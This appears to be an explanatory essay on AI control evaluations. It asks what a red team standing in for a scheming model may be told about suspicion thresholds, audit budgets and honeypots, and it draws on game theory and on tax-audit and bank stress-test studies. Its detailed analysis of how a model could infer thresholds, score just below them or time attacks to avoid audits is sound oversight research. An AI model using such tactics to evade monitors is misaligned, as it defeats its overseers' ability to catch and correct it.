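# How much a red team may know about monitoring thresholds and audit budgets in control evaluations

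## What is the red team told, and how does a control evaluation produce a safety figure?

A control evaluation tests whether the safety measures around an AI model would hold if the model were trying to defeat them. A red team, made up of people or other models, plays the part of a hostile model and gets the work and access that the real model would have. The evaluators count how often the safety measures stop the red team and express the result as a figure, such as the share of harmful attempts that the overseers caught. A developer can use this figure when deciding whether to deploy the model.

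Evaluators test in this way because current training methods cannot guarantee that a model's goals match what its developers intended. *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from this problem and focuses on models used inside AI companies, where they may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that nearly all frontier systems are monitored, though with varying rigour. They add that developers often treat monitoring as an essential part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

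The safety figure depends on how good the safety measures are, how able the red team is, and what the red team knows. For instance, an evaluator has to decide whether to tell the red team how many actions a human will review each week. An information affordance is a piece of knowledge about the oversight that the evaluator gives the red team. Two evaluations of the same safety measures can produce different figures because the evaluators gave their red teams different information affordances.

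### Who the red team stands in for

A model is scheming if it secretly works against its overseers while appearing to cooperate. Control evaluations call a model trusted if the overseers believe it is not scheming, and untrusted if it is capable and might be scheming. Trusted models are usually weaker, and the overseers can use them as monitors. The Alignment Forum post *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats* explains that the red team builds a hostile substitute for every untrusted model to approximate the worst that the model might do once deployed.

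The red team usually has two jobs at once. In AISI's test environments, the main task is a legitimate request, such as a piece of programming, and the side task is a specific kind of subversion that the red team must carry out without the safety measures catching it. The evaluators also need runs in which a model does only the main task, to learn how the monitor responds to honest work.

The resulting figure is conditional on the model scheming. If the red team is caught in 90% of its attempts, the evaluators have learned something about what would happen if the model were scheming, but not how likely it is to be scheming. One advantage is that the result doesn't depend on catching the real model off guard, because the red team attacks on the evaluators' instructions. This matters because Casper and colleagues warn that models can now often detect a test, which makes test results less trustworthy.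 The red team must still make a proper effort, which is a problem of its own if the red team is itself a model.

AISI sketched how a developer might argue from a control evaluation that a model will not leak sensitive information. The argument rests on three claims: that the red team brought out the model's full ability to leak data, that the safety measures work at least as well in deployment as in the test, and that the developer extrapolated cautiously from the test to deployment. What the red team is told affects all three. A red team that knows less than the deployed model could find out has not shown everything the model could do.

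### Monitors, thresholds, audits and honeypots

A monitor is a system that reads the untrusted model's work and gives it a suspicion score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by what it sees, when it gives a score, and how it produces that score. The paper studies misuse by outsiders but takes much of its set-up from control research. In most of its tests, a language model rates the work from 1 to 10 several times, and the score is the average. The monitor can be a strong model. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical to have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning.

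The suspicion threshold is the score above which the system blocks an action or sends it for audit. An audit is a careful, costly review, often by a person, and the audit budget is the number or share of actions that overseers can afford to audit. The size of that budget depends on the work. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), from a start-up that builds fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, assumes that a human review costs $1, while the median payment is $0.007. At that price, nobody will review payments one by one. An AI company monitoring changes to its own security systems can justify far more review.

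Auditing, unlike blocking, may catch an attack too late to prevent harm. A review on Friday may reveal that a model copied confidential data on Tuesday, but it cannot bring the data back. Pramod and colleagues therefore credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carries out the overall goal. When attacks split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, their best monitors separated harmful from harmless transcripts well, but every monitor they tested was poor at flagging the harm within that interval. The same runs can therefore produce a good or bad safety figure, depending on whether the evaluator counts every detected attack or only those flagged in time.

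A honeypot is a planted opportunity to misbehave that looks real but does no harm if the model takes it, such as a file of passwords that open nothing. Honeypots can reveal a model that misbehaves when it has what looks like a real chance. They can also deter misbehavior, since a scheming model that suspects a trap has a reason to leave a real opportunity alone. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, records disagreement over whether honeypot results are meaningful evidence at all.

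### The four pieces of knowledge

An evaluator can tell the red team, or withhold from it, each of the following:

- the suspicion threshold, for example that the system audits anything scoring above 7;
- the audit budget, for example that people review 100 actions a week;
- which model does the monitoring;
- how often the overseers plant honeypots, for example that one opportunity in 20 is fake.

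A red team may have advantages other than knowledge of the oversight, such as more attempts, more computing power, more time to prepare or a more capable model. AISI has suggested making red-team models more realistic by altering their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Any of these can lower measured safety. If an evaluator reveals the threshold and allows ten times the attempts in the same experiment, and the safety figure falls, the evaluator cannot tell which change was responsible. To measure how a piece of knowledge affects the figure, the evaluator has to keep everything else the same.

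Knowing a rule is also different from knowing its outcome. Suppose the overseers audit 2% of actions at random. A red team that knows only this rule knows that each harmful action has a 2% chance of being audited, but it cannot pick a safer moment to act. If it takes three harmful actions, the chance that at least one is audited is about 6%. If the red team also knows which particular actions will go unaudited, it can act harmfully only in those cases, and the chance falls to zero. An evaluation that gives the red team this information no longer measures the effect of the audits.

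The distinction between rules and outcomes is less clear for thresholds. The threshold's value is a rule, and the score a particular action will get is an outcome. But a red team with its own copy of the monitor could score a draft before submitting it. If the monitor always gives the same text the same score, a red team that also knows the threshold would know the outcome in advance. Most of the monitors in Pramod and colleagues' tests sample their scores, which leaves some uncertainty, though averaging over several samples reduces it.

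### A worked example

Suppose a company's untrusted model performs 10,000 honest actions a week, and the company can perform 100 audits. The monitor gives each action a score, and the scores of honest actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or N(0,1). Harmful actions look more suspicious on average, and their scores follow N(2,1). The two distributions overlap, so some honest actions score higher than some harmful ones.

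The overseers want to use their 100 audits on the most suspicious work, so they set the threshold at the score that only 1% of honest actions exceed. For N(0,1), this is about 2.33. A harmful action has a mean score of 2, so it must score 0.33 standard deviations above that mean to trigger an audit, which happens about 37% of the time. If audits always recognise harm, this is also the company's chance of catching a single harmful action, compared with 1% if it chose its 100 audits at random.

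With 200 audits, the threshold drops to about 2.05, the score that 2% of honest actions exceed, and the catch rate rises to 48%. The table gives the same calculation for other budgets. Its last column assumes three attempts with independent scores.

| Audits a week | Share of honest actions | Threshold | Chance of catching one harmful action | Chance of catching at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
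| 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 36% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 2.58 | 28% | 63% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 75% |
| 200 | 2% | 2.05 | 48% | 86% |
| 500 | 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.28 | 76% | 99% |

In general, if b is the share of honest actions that the overseers can audit, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the threshold is t = Φ⁻¹(1 − b) and the catch rate is 1 − Φ(t − 2). The threshold is the 1 − b quantile of the honest scores, so the audit budget fixes it and the overseers do not choose it separately. The false-positive rate, or the share of honest actions that the monitor flags, is also b.

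Strictly, harmful actions use up audits too. Pramod and colleagues discuss this when they compare their audit budget with that of Greenblatt and colleagues. Their own budget limits flags on harmless traffic, while Greenblatt and colleagues' 2024 work on AI control limited flags on all traffic to 2%. The two limits are effectively the same when harmful actions are rare. If the company's model takes three harmful actions in a week, the auditors will find on average about one of them, among roughly 100 honest actions.

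The four affordances are not independent. A red team that knows the audit budget and the distribution of honest scores can calculate the threshold as above, so an evaluator who grants both but withholds the threshold has withheld very little. Knowing only the budget is less useful. A red team that wrongly believed the honest scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 would put the threshold at 3.49 instead of 2.33. To learn the true distribution, it would need to see scores or run the monitor itself on ordinary work, so knowing which model does the monitoring can also help it find the threshold.

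Even then, a little uncertainty remains. If the overseers audit the 100 highest scores each week, the threshold moves slightly with that week's traffic, though it would stay within about 0.07 of 2.33 in 19 weeks out of 20. If they fix the threshold instead, the weekly number of audits varies, mostly between 80 and 120.

Unlike a normal distribution, real scores come in steps. A monitor that rates work in whole numbers from 1 to 10 offers only ten possible thresholds, and the budget may fall between two of them. Pramod and colleagues built one monitor that gave its highest score to about a quarter of harmless transcripts. No threshold could bring its false-positive rate down to their 10% budget, and they left it out of the main comparison. Srivastava and Paul had a milder version of this problem. They aimed to block 1% of legitimate traffic and blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% in three runs. Coarse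 scores also make the threshold easier for the red team to infer, since there are only a few candidates.

Catch rates also depend on the budget in real detectors. Srivastava and Paul refitted the same fraud detector to review budgets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% and got catch rates of 26%, 44%, 44% and 69%. They conclude that the catch rate is a function of the budget, not a property of the detector. If a control evaluation reports only that "the monitor caught 69%", readers can't interpret that figure without knowing the audit budget.

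### Several attempts

A scheming model might act more than once. If it makes three independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of detection, the probability that all three go undetected is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 25%. The overseers therefore catch at least one about 75% of the time.

The right figure to report, 37% or 75%, depends on the harm. If a single successful action would be a disaster, such as copying the model's weights out of the company, the relevant number is the 63% chance that the first attempt succeeds. If the harm needs many steps and one detection stops the whole plan, repeated attempts favour the overseers. A model that keeps going until the first detection would complete an average of 1.7 harmful actions at 100 audits a week, and 1.1 at 200.

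The 75% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the attempts are independent. Three attempts that use the same idea will tend to get similar scores. If all three get exactly the same score, the chance of catching at least one is still 37%. The true chance for related attempts lies somewhere between 37% and 75%, and an evaluator can find it only by running whole sequences, not by multiplying the result for single actions.

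The same caution applies to adding monitors. Two monitors that each catch 37% would together catch 60% if their failures were unrelated. In introducing AISI's May 2026 report on the loss of oversight, Jordan Taylor lists which monitoring approaches fail together among the questions most in need of research. More monitors also mean more false alarms. Seven independent checks that each flag 10% of honest work would together flag 52% of it. Srivastava and Paul put the combined figure for their own seven detectors at 47%, so they set one budget for the whole system. A red team that knows a single monitor's budget may therefore not know how many actions people will review.

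### How many trials it takes

We have so far treated the catch rate as known, but a control evaluation estimates it from a limited number of attempts. With 300 attempts and a true rate of 37%, the estimate will usually fall within about five or six percentage points of the truth. With around 30 cases for each kind of fraud, Srivastava and Paul give a margin of 19 points either way and advise readers to ignore smaller differences. An evaluator with samples of that size could not tell a 37% catch rate from a 48% one, and so could not detect the effect of an information affordance that changed the catch rate by 11 points.

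Even if the overseers catch all 300 of a red team's attempts, the true miss rate may be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean record over 300 attempts therefore still allows a miss rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit after n attempts without a miss is about 3/n, a rule medical researchers use for side effects that never appeared in a trial. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a miss. Srivastava and Paul follow the same practice for one of their detectors, which raised no false alarms in 80 cases, and report a false alarm rate of at most 3.8%.

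The rule also holds within subgroups, as the drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but the bound is looser there. If the 300 attempts consist of 50 each of six kinds of sabotage, the evaluator can say only that the miss rate for any one kind is probably below 6%. Near-duplicates weaken the result further. Srivastava and Paul found that one set of 758 texts in their benchmark contained only 51 different ones. If a monitor caught every attempt in such a set, counting all 758 texts would suggest a bound of 0.4%, while counting only the 51 different ones would suggest 6%, which is closer to what the evaluator has learned.

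*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the search was whenever a count is zero. In a control evaluation, the answer depends largely on the red team. If a red team that does not know the monitoring threshold fails in all 300 attempts, the result bounds the miss rate for attackers who also do not know it. More such attempts will tighten that bound but will not extend it to an attacker who knows the threshold.

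### What the example assumes

The example makes the strong assumption that the red team's scores do not depend on what it knows. The scores of its harmful actions follow N(2,1) whatever the evaluator reveals, so no information affordance changes the share that the overseers catch. If the red team learns that the threshold is 2.33, the overseers still catch 37% of its actions. The rise to 48% came from the company paying for another 100 audits, and would have happened whether or not the red team knew about them.

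The red team benefits more from what it knows when it can respond by choosing a less conspicuous action, waiting, or not acting at all. If knowing the threshold let the red team lower its average score only slightly, from 2 to 1.7, the catch rate at 100 audits would fall from 37% to 27%, a drop as large as the gain from doubling the audits.

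## What does it change if the red team knows the suspicion threshold?

A red team that knows the suspicion threshold can plan its actions to score just below it. How much this helps depends on how well the red team can predict its own scores, and on how much harm it must give up to look less suspicious. Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in tax offices, bank regulators and lenders, which all apply thresholds to people or firms that have a reason to change their behavior in response.

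### A known threshold and a random one

In a simple textbook case, a violator can choose any amount of harm x between 0 and 1, and an action with harm x gets a suspicion score of x. The overseers block every action that scores above the threshold, and a blocked action does no harm. If the threshold is 0.5 and the violator knows it, the violator does 0.5 of harm every time and the overseers never catch it.

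Now suppose the overseers draw a new threshold for each action, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average threshold is still 0.5. An action with harm x gets through if the threshold is at least x, which happens with probability 1 − x, so the expected harm is x(1 − x). This is highest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The violator chooses the same action as before, but the overseers now catch it half the time.

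A secret but fixed threshold differs from one drawn at random for each action. A violator who doesn't know the fixed threshold, and thinks all values equally likely, does the same calculation and also chooses 0.5. The overseers never catch it if the threshold is 0.6 and always catch it if the threshold is 0.4. Once one action at 0.5 has gone through, the violator can safely repeat it. If the threshold is redrawn each time, the violator learns nothing from an earlier success, and three such actions have a 12.5% chance of all getting through.

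Penalties also work better with a random threshold. If the violator loses 0.5 each time the overseers catch it, its expected return is x(1 − x) − 0.5x, and its best choice drops to 0.25. If it loses 1, it does best by doing nothing. A penalty has no effect on a violator that knows the threshold is 0.5, because it is never caught.

Real monitors make errors, which have some of the same effect as a random threshold. Suppose the score is x plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A violator who knows that the threshold is 0.5 does best by choosing an x of about 0.39. The overseers catch it 14% of the time, and its expected take is 0.34, down from 0.5 with an error-free monitor. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the expected take is 0.28, close to the 0.25 under the random threshold. Knowing the threshold therefore helps a red team most when the monitor is precise,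 or when the team can find out an action's score before committing to it.

### What random thresholds cost

A randomly drawn threshold flags a lot of honest work when it is low. If honest scores become steadily rarer from 0 to 1, a share (1 − t)² of honest work scores above a threshold t. A threshold of 0.1 then flags 81% of honest work, and a threshold of 0.9 flags 1%. Choosing between the two with equal probability flags 41% on average, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 flags 25%. The table compares the fixed threshold with two random ones.

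| Threshold | Violator's best choice | Chance of catching it | Expected harm | Honest work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 and known | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Drawn from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.375 | 25% | 0.28 | 27% |
| Drawn from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 33% |

The narrower range achieves most of the reduction in harm for a quarter of the additional false alarms.

The same drawback appears in the earlier example of a company with 10,000 honest actions and 100 audits a week, where the audit budget fixes the threshold at 2.33. If the company instead draws a threshold between 1.83 and 2.83 each week, it flags about 125 honest actions on average, ranging from 23 at the highest threshold to 336 at the lowest. Drawing a new threshold for every action would even out the workload, but the average would still be 125. To get back to 100, the company has to move the whole range up by about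 0.09. It then catches 34% of harmful actions from a red team that doesn't adapt, compared with 37% under the fixed threshold. Random thresholds therefore slightly lower measured safety against a red team that ignores them, and help only against one that adapts.

### The game-theoretic argument for random thresholds

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, work out when a defender should randomise. In their game, an attacker picks an action that brings a reward, but receives a fixed penalty if the defender flags it. The defender gains whatever the attacker loses, minus a penalty for false alarms. Both sides know how honest users, who are not strategic, tend to behave.

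The paper looks for Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In most cases, the defender does not use a fixed rule in any equilibrium. If it did, the attacker would choose an action that the rule misses, and if the attacker then always chose that action, the defender would change the rule to flag exactly that action.

In equilibrium, the defender loses nothing by using only thresholds on the attacker's reward. With 20 possible actions there are more than a million ways to decide which ones to flag, but only 21 threshold rules, including the rule that flags nothing. The defender then picks among these at random. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the possible rewards in increasing order, and c is the attacker's cost of detection, the weight on a threshold at rᵢ is mostly

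(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c.

This weight leaves the attacker indifferent between neighbouring actions. Moving up from rᵢ₋₁ to rᵢ adds rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ to the reward, but also raises the chance of incurring c by just enough to cancel the gain.

The formula reproduces the uniform draw over thresholds from 0 to 1 in a variant of the textbook case, where a violator whose action is flagged keeps x but loses 1. This holds only if false alarms do little enough harm. Suppose the defender's expected loss from flagging all honest users is four times its expected gain from detecting every attacker, and honest behaviour is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The defender then draws only thresholds above 0.75, and three-quarters of the time it flags nothing. A defender who thinks attackers are very rare could be in this position.

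The equilibrium strategy also maximises the defender's worst-case payoff. The attacker cannot push the defender below that payoff even if it knows the probability of every threshold, so the defender needs to hide only which threshold was drawn.

Several assumptions limit what this means for AI oversight. The attacker keeps its reward even when detected, which fits audits done after the harm but not monitors that block actions. Dritsoula and colleagues say their model cannot capture spam filtering for this reason, since a blocked email earns the spammer nothing. The analysis also assumes that the penalty for detection is the same for every attack and that the two sides play only once. Its thresholds apply to the attacker's reward, whereas a monitor's threshold applies to a suspicion score. A mildly suspicious action could be very valuable to a scheming model, and a suspicion threshold would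 then be set in the wrong place.

### Firms just below a known threshold

Spain's tax authority provides a field test of how people respond to a known threshold. In 1995 it set up a special unit to monitor firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms on both sides of the threshold face the same taxes and reporting rules, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and its auditors are better qualified.

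In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) studied 285,570 firms that reported revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. They estimated how many firms would have reported each amount without the €6 million threshold by fitting a smooth curve to the distribution of reported revenue, leaving out the area around the threshold. Compared with this estimate, clearly more firms reported revenue just below €6 million, and fewer reported revenue just above it.

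They estimate from the size of the excess that firms near the threshold cut their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6%. This average includes firms that did not react. The firms that reacted cut theirs by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%.

The excess of firms just below the threshold appeared in every year of the study. Small firms also qualified for a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower if they stayed under a separate revenue limit, but firms did not gather below that limit. They apparently cared more about avoiding auditors than about the tax break. Much of the response also looks like misreporting. Firms just below the threshold reported higher material costs and lower wages relative to revenue than firms just above it, which wouldn't be expected if they had only produced less.

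The response varied by sector. The average cut was between €110,000 and €150,000 in sectors that sell mostly to other firms, such as metal manufacturing and transport, and €60,000 to €70,000 among retailers, restaurants and hotels. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez attribute the difference to the records that sales between firms leave on both sides, which make additional auditors more likely to find evasion. By the same logic, a red team gains more from knowing the threshold when the audits above it are effective, because it has little reason to avoid auditors who rarely recognise harm.

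Many firms stayed just above €6 million, perhaps because adjusting was too costly or their managers were honest. A red team has instructions to attack, so only a lack of skill would hold it back. Firms could also choose the number they reported, while a red team usually has to guess what score an action will get.

### The case against secrecy

The Spanish study compares a known threshold with no threshold, so it cannot show whether secrecy would have worked better. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) address that question in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*. In Italy, the tax authority gave small firms and self-employed people software that calculated an expected revenue for each of them, and those who declared at least that amount faced a lower risk of audit. Using more than 26 million tax files from 2007 to 2016, Di Gregorio and Paradisi estimate that firms declared 6.3% to 7.7% more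 revenue than they would have if the thresholds had been secret. They had to model the secret case because Italy never tried it. Disclosure gave some firms a reason to declare less and others a reason to declare more, and the increase was larger than the decrease.

Spanish firms avoided scrutiny by reporting less revenue, while Italian firms avoided it by reporting more. A model stays below a suspicion threshold by looking harmless. If it can look less suspicious only by doing less harm, disclosing the threshold can help the overseers, but only if actions above the threshold often get through. Suppose audits above a threshold of 0.5 stop harm only 40% of the time. A violator who doesn't know the threshold and tries for 1 does 0.6 of harm on average, while one who knows it and wants to avoid audits settles for 0.5. If the overseers blocked everything above the threshold, as in the textbook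 case, disclosure would raise the harm from 0 to 0.5. Disclosure also has no such benefit if the model can lower its score and still do just as much harm.

Secrecy can also discourage useful behaviour. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) analyses this for the tests regulators use to check whether banks would survive a crisis. In the paper's model, the bank knows the pass mark but not the regulator's estimate of what a risky asset would be worth in a crisis. Hiding that estimate is closer to hiding an action's suspicion score than to hiding the threshold. The bank knows the asset's true value and always wants to invest, while the regulator wants it to invest only if the value is high enough.

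If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank invests whenever the estimate passes, even if it knows the asset is bad. Under secrecy, it has to weigh the risk of failing. If passing brings a gain u, failing costs c and the chance of passing is p, the bank invests only if

p × u ≥ (1 − p) × c.

If u is 1 and c is 2, the bank needs a two-thirds chance of passing. Good assets are more likely to pass, so the bank now uses what it knows. But if c is 9, the bank needs a 90% chance, and it may turn down investments that the regulator would welcome.

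If the pass mark is fixed and secrecy would make the bank much too cautious, the regulator does better by revealing its estimate. If the regulator can set the pass mark freely, secrecy is always better than full disclosure, because the regulator can make the test easier so that the bank makes good investments it would otherwise avoid, without letting it game the estimate. Full disclosure can be better when one pass mark has to serve very different banks. Partial disclosure, such as telling the bank only whether the estimate exceeds some level, is sometimes better than complete secrecy.

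US policy has moved towards disclosure since then. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Board (2025) invited comment on its stress-test models and proposed a process for disclosing more about them. Volkova, in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, reports concern that banks could use the models to lower their capital requirements. According to Hintze (2026), a 2024 lawsuit over the opaque models prompted the change, and the disclosure framework was still open for comment in February 2026.

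Hiding a decision rule can also make the decision-maker's own judgments less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender whose applicants can change some of their features, such as how much of their credit they use, to get a loan. The lender expects this and sets a stricter rule. Applicants respond to the rule itself if the lender publishes it, and otherwise to an estimate they learn from other people's results. The "price of opacity" is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule.

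A small mistake by applicants can have a large effect. People change their features only as much as they think necessary, so many end up very close to where they believe the boundary is. If they place it slightly too low, all of them fall short. Ghalme and colleagues define an "enlargement set" of everyone whose result depends on whether they respond to the true rule or to their approximation. They prove that everyone in this set would get a loan under a published rule and be refused under a secret one.

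The price of opacity must be positive if the enlargement set contains more than twice the share of applicants that the lender misjudges under a published rule. Let E be the share of applicants in the set and e the published rule's error rate. Secrecy corrects the lender's mistakes about unqualified people in the set, who make up at most e of all applicants, but it creates new mistakes about everyone else in the set, who make up at least E − e. Errors therefore rise by at least E − 2e. If the published rule misjudges 5% of applicants, secrecy makes the lender less accurate whenever the set contains more than 10% of all applicants. With a smaller set, the price may be positive or negative.

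In an experiment with artificial data, keeping the rule secret raised its error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few results. The increase levelled off at about 30 points once they had seen around 100, even though they could by then approximate the rule very accurately. In a second experiment, which used 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper, the increase was about nine points when applicants had seen few results and still about four when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had few results to learn from, about half of the qualified applicants who would have been accepted under a published rule were rejected.

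### Why these results may not apply to a hostile model

Secrecy does harm in the lending and stress-test studies because the lender wants to approve qualified applicants and the regulator wants banks to make good investments. It might also lead an honest AI model to avoid useful work that looks suspicious, such as repairing a security flaw. But overseers lose nothing if secrecy makes a scheming model too cautious to attack.

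The price of opacity changes sign if every applicant is unqualified. Everyone in the enlargement set still gets a loan under the published rule and is refused under the secret one, but every refusal is now correct. The price of opacity is then −E, so secrecy either improves the lender's accuracy or leaves it unchanged. A control evaluation is equivalent to this case because it measures what happens if the model is scheming.

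In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) separate the two kinds of opponent faced by a decision-maker who judges applicants one at a time. An adversary chooses who comes next and tries to cause mistakes, while each applicant only wants approval and can switch to one of up to Δ other sets of features. If the decision-maker never randomises, the adversary can in the worst case force Δ times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule would make. For example, if Δ is 10 and the best fixed rule makes 50 mistakes, the adversary can force 500.

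Randomising helps only if applicants see, before they respond, which rule the decision-maker has drawn. If they know only the probabilities, the worst-case number of mistakes still grows in proportion to Δ. If they see the drawn rule, and the adversary chose the sequence of applicants in advance, the number of additional mistakes over T applicants grows roughly as T^(2/3). For a million applicants, T^(2/3) is 10,000, so the additional mistakes become small relative to the number of applicants. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the decision-maker needs randomness against the adversary but benefits from showing applicants the drawn rule.

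This doesn't support showing the drawn threshold to a scheming model. Such a model acts as both the adversary, choosing what to attempt, and the applicant, choosing how to present it, so it would know the threshold in both roles. The method behind the T^(2/3) result also involves approving everybody at random moments, so that applicants have no reason to change their features and the decision-maker can learn from their true ones. Overseers can't approve everything a scheming model does, even occasionally.

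### What happens to measured safety

When the threshold is fixed but hidden from the red team, the result depends partly on how well the red team guesses it. In the textbook case with a threshold of 0.5, the overseers catch every attempt by a red team that tries for 1 and none by a red team that tries for 0.4. A high catch rate may therefore mean only that the red team guessed badly.

If telling the red team the threshold, with nothing else changed, lowers the catch rate from 37% to 27%, then ten percentage points of the original catch rate depended on keeping the threshold secret. An evaluation needs about 340 independent attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

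The catch rate alone can also make oversight look like a complete failure when it has limited the harm. A violator who knows that the threshold is 0.5 is never caught, but the threshold still halves the harm the violator can do. A red team that tries for only 0.1 because it fears a low threshold is never caught either, but does a fifth as much harm. Evaluators who reveal the threshold should therefore report how much harm got past the overseers as well as how many attempts they caught.

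Withholding the threshold works only while the red team can't infer it. Ghalme and colleagues note that outsiders can often learn a secret rule from its results, and mention a German project that collected people's credit scores to reconstruct the formula behind them. If a red team makes 300 attempts against one fixed threshold and sees which the monitor flagged, its later attempts no longer show how an uninformed attacker would do. The evaluator should report what feedback the red team received and, if it received any, report results for early and late attempts separately.

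If the threshold is random, the evaluator can tell the red team how it is drawn without revealing the value drawn. If the red team in the textbook case knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, its expected harm is at most 0.25 per attempt, whatever it chooses. If it also sees each draw in advance, it can match the draw every time, and the overseers never catch it. Its average harm is then 0.5, the same as with a known fixed threshold.

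## What does it change if the red team knows the audit budget?

A red team that knows the audit budget may know only the overall audit rate, for example that people review 100 of every 10,000 actions. Or it may also know the schedule, meaning which actions or days the auditors will pick, or how many audits are left this week. When auditors choose at random, knowing only the rate doesn't help a red team that has to attack anyway, but knowing the schedule lets it avoid every audit. How much it helps to know the number of audits left depends on whether the red team can delay its attack.

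A scheming model, unlike a red team told to attack, can also use the audit rate to decide whether an attack is worthwhile. Researchers have studied this decision in arms control, tax collection and environmental protection.

### The audit rate that deters a violation

Suppose a violation brings the violator a gain g if nobody audits it and a loss f if somebody does. If the overseers audit a share p of actions at random, the expected return from a violation is

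(1 − p) × g − p × f.

If a violation gains g when it isn't audited and loses f when it is, its expected payoff at audit rate p is (1 − p)g − pf, which is zero when p = g/(g + f). At any higher audit rate, the violator does better by behaving, assuming honest work brings neither gain nor loss. With g = 1 and f = 19, the critical rate is 1/20, or 5%, so a company with 10,000 actions a week needs just over 500 audits a week. If it can audit only 100, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain to deter violations.

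*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) models inspections that expose a violation only with probability λ, which raises the critical rate to g/[λ(g + f)]. If auditors recognise 80% of harmful actions, the company needs 625 audits instead of 500. If they recognise less than 5%, even auditing every action would not deter the violator.

The company in the earlier example audits the most suspicious actions rather than a random sample. Deterrence therefore depends on the chance that it audits a harmful action, which was 37% with 100 audits. At that rate, a penalty of about 1.7 times the gain is enough to deter a violation. A violator that knows only that the company audits 1% of actions could badly underestimate its risk of being audited.

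If a violator loses nothing by being caught (f = 0), the critical rate is 100%, so it gains from attacking unless the overseers audit everything. Kolokoltsov and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an inspected violator expects to lose more in fines than it gains. A scheming model might be in this position if it expects its developers to replace it soon whatever it does. Audits can still catch such a model, even if they don't deter it. A very large gain has almost the same effect. If copying its own weights out of the company were worth ten times what the model would lose by failing, the overseers would have to audit more than 91% of its actions to deter it.

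### Announcing the rate

Overseers who can audit often enough to deter attacks may do better by announcing their audit rate. When neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, both end up acting at random, because the overseers would have no reason to audit if they were sure the violator would behave, but it would attack if they stopped.

Suppose g is 1 and f is 19, as before. The overseers lose 1 when they audit an honest action, 20 when they catch a violation, and 100 when they miss one. In equilibrium, they audit 5% of the time and the violator attacks one time in 81, which leaves each side indifferent between its options. The overseers' expected loss is about 1.23 per action. If they can instead commit to auditing slightly more than 5% of the time, and the violator believes them, it never attacks and their expected loss falls to about 0.05 per action.

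This is known as inspector leadership. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Michael Maschler and extends it to inspectees who might break the rules more than once. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, similarly conclude that when inspections can raise false alarms, an inspectee who knows the procedure obeys the rules under reasonable assumptions. The announcement has to be credible, since the overseers would save money by skipping audits once the inspectee obeys. Von Stengel suggests randomizing with a roulette wheel or another device whose odds the inspectee can verify.

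Announcing an audit rate too low to deter attacks can do harm. Suppose the critical rate is 5% and the overseers audit 1%. A violator that believed the rate was 10% would have behaved, and the announcement gives it a reason to attack. A violator that believed the rate was 0.1% was already attacking and will continue.

### Telling firms their chance of an audit

*Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which Uruguay's tax authority sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms to test how they react to this kind of information. In the main part, some firms got a letter with general tax information. Others got the same letter plus the probability of being audited at least once in the next three years and the usual penalty for evasion. The researchers calculated each probability from a random sample of 50 similar firms, so it varied by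 chance, from 2% to 25% with an average of 11.7%, without being deceptive.

Over the following year, firms that received the audit figures paid about 7% more value-added tax than firms that received the general letter. The size of the stated probability made no detectable difference. Raising it by one percentage point changed payments by an estimated −0.06%, while the standard economic model of tax evasion, fitted to Uruguay's evasion rate, predicted an increase of about 4.5%.

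The letters also seem to have made audits look less likely. In a survey nine months later, firms that had received audit figures put their chance of an audit at 35.2% on average, compared with 40.7% for firms that had not. According to the deterrence formula, the letters should therefore have reduced payments. Bergolo and colleagues think the mention of audits frightened firms, and that frightened people largely ignore probabilities.

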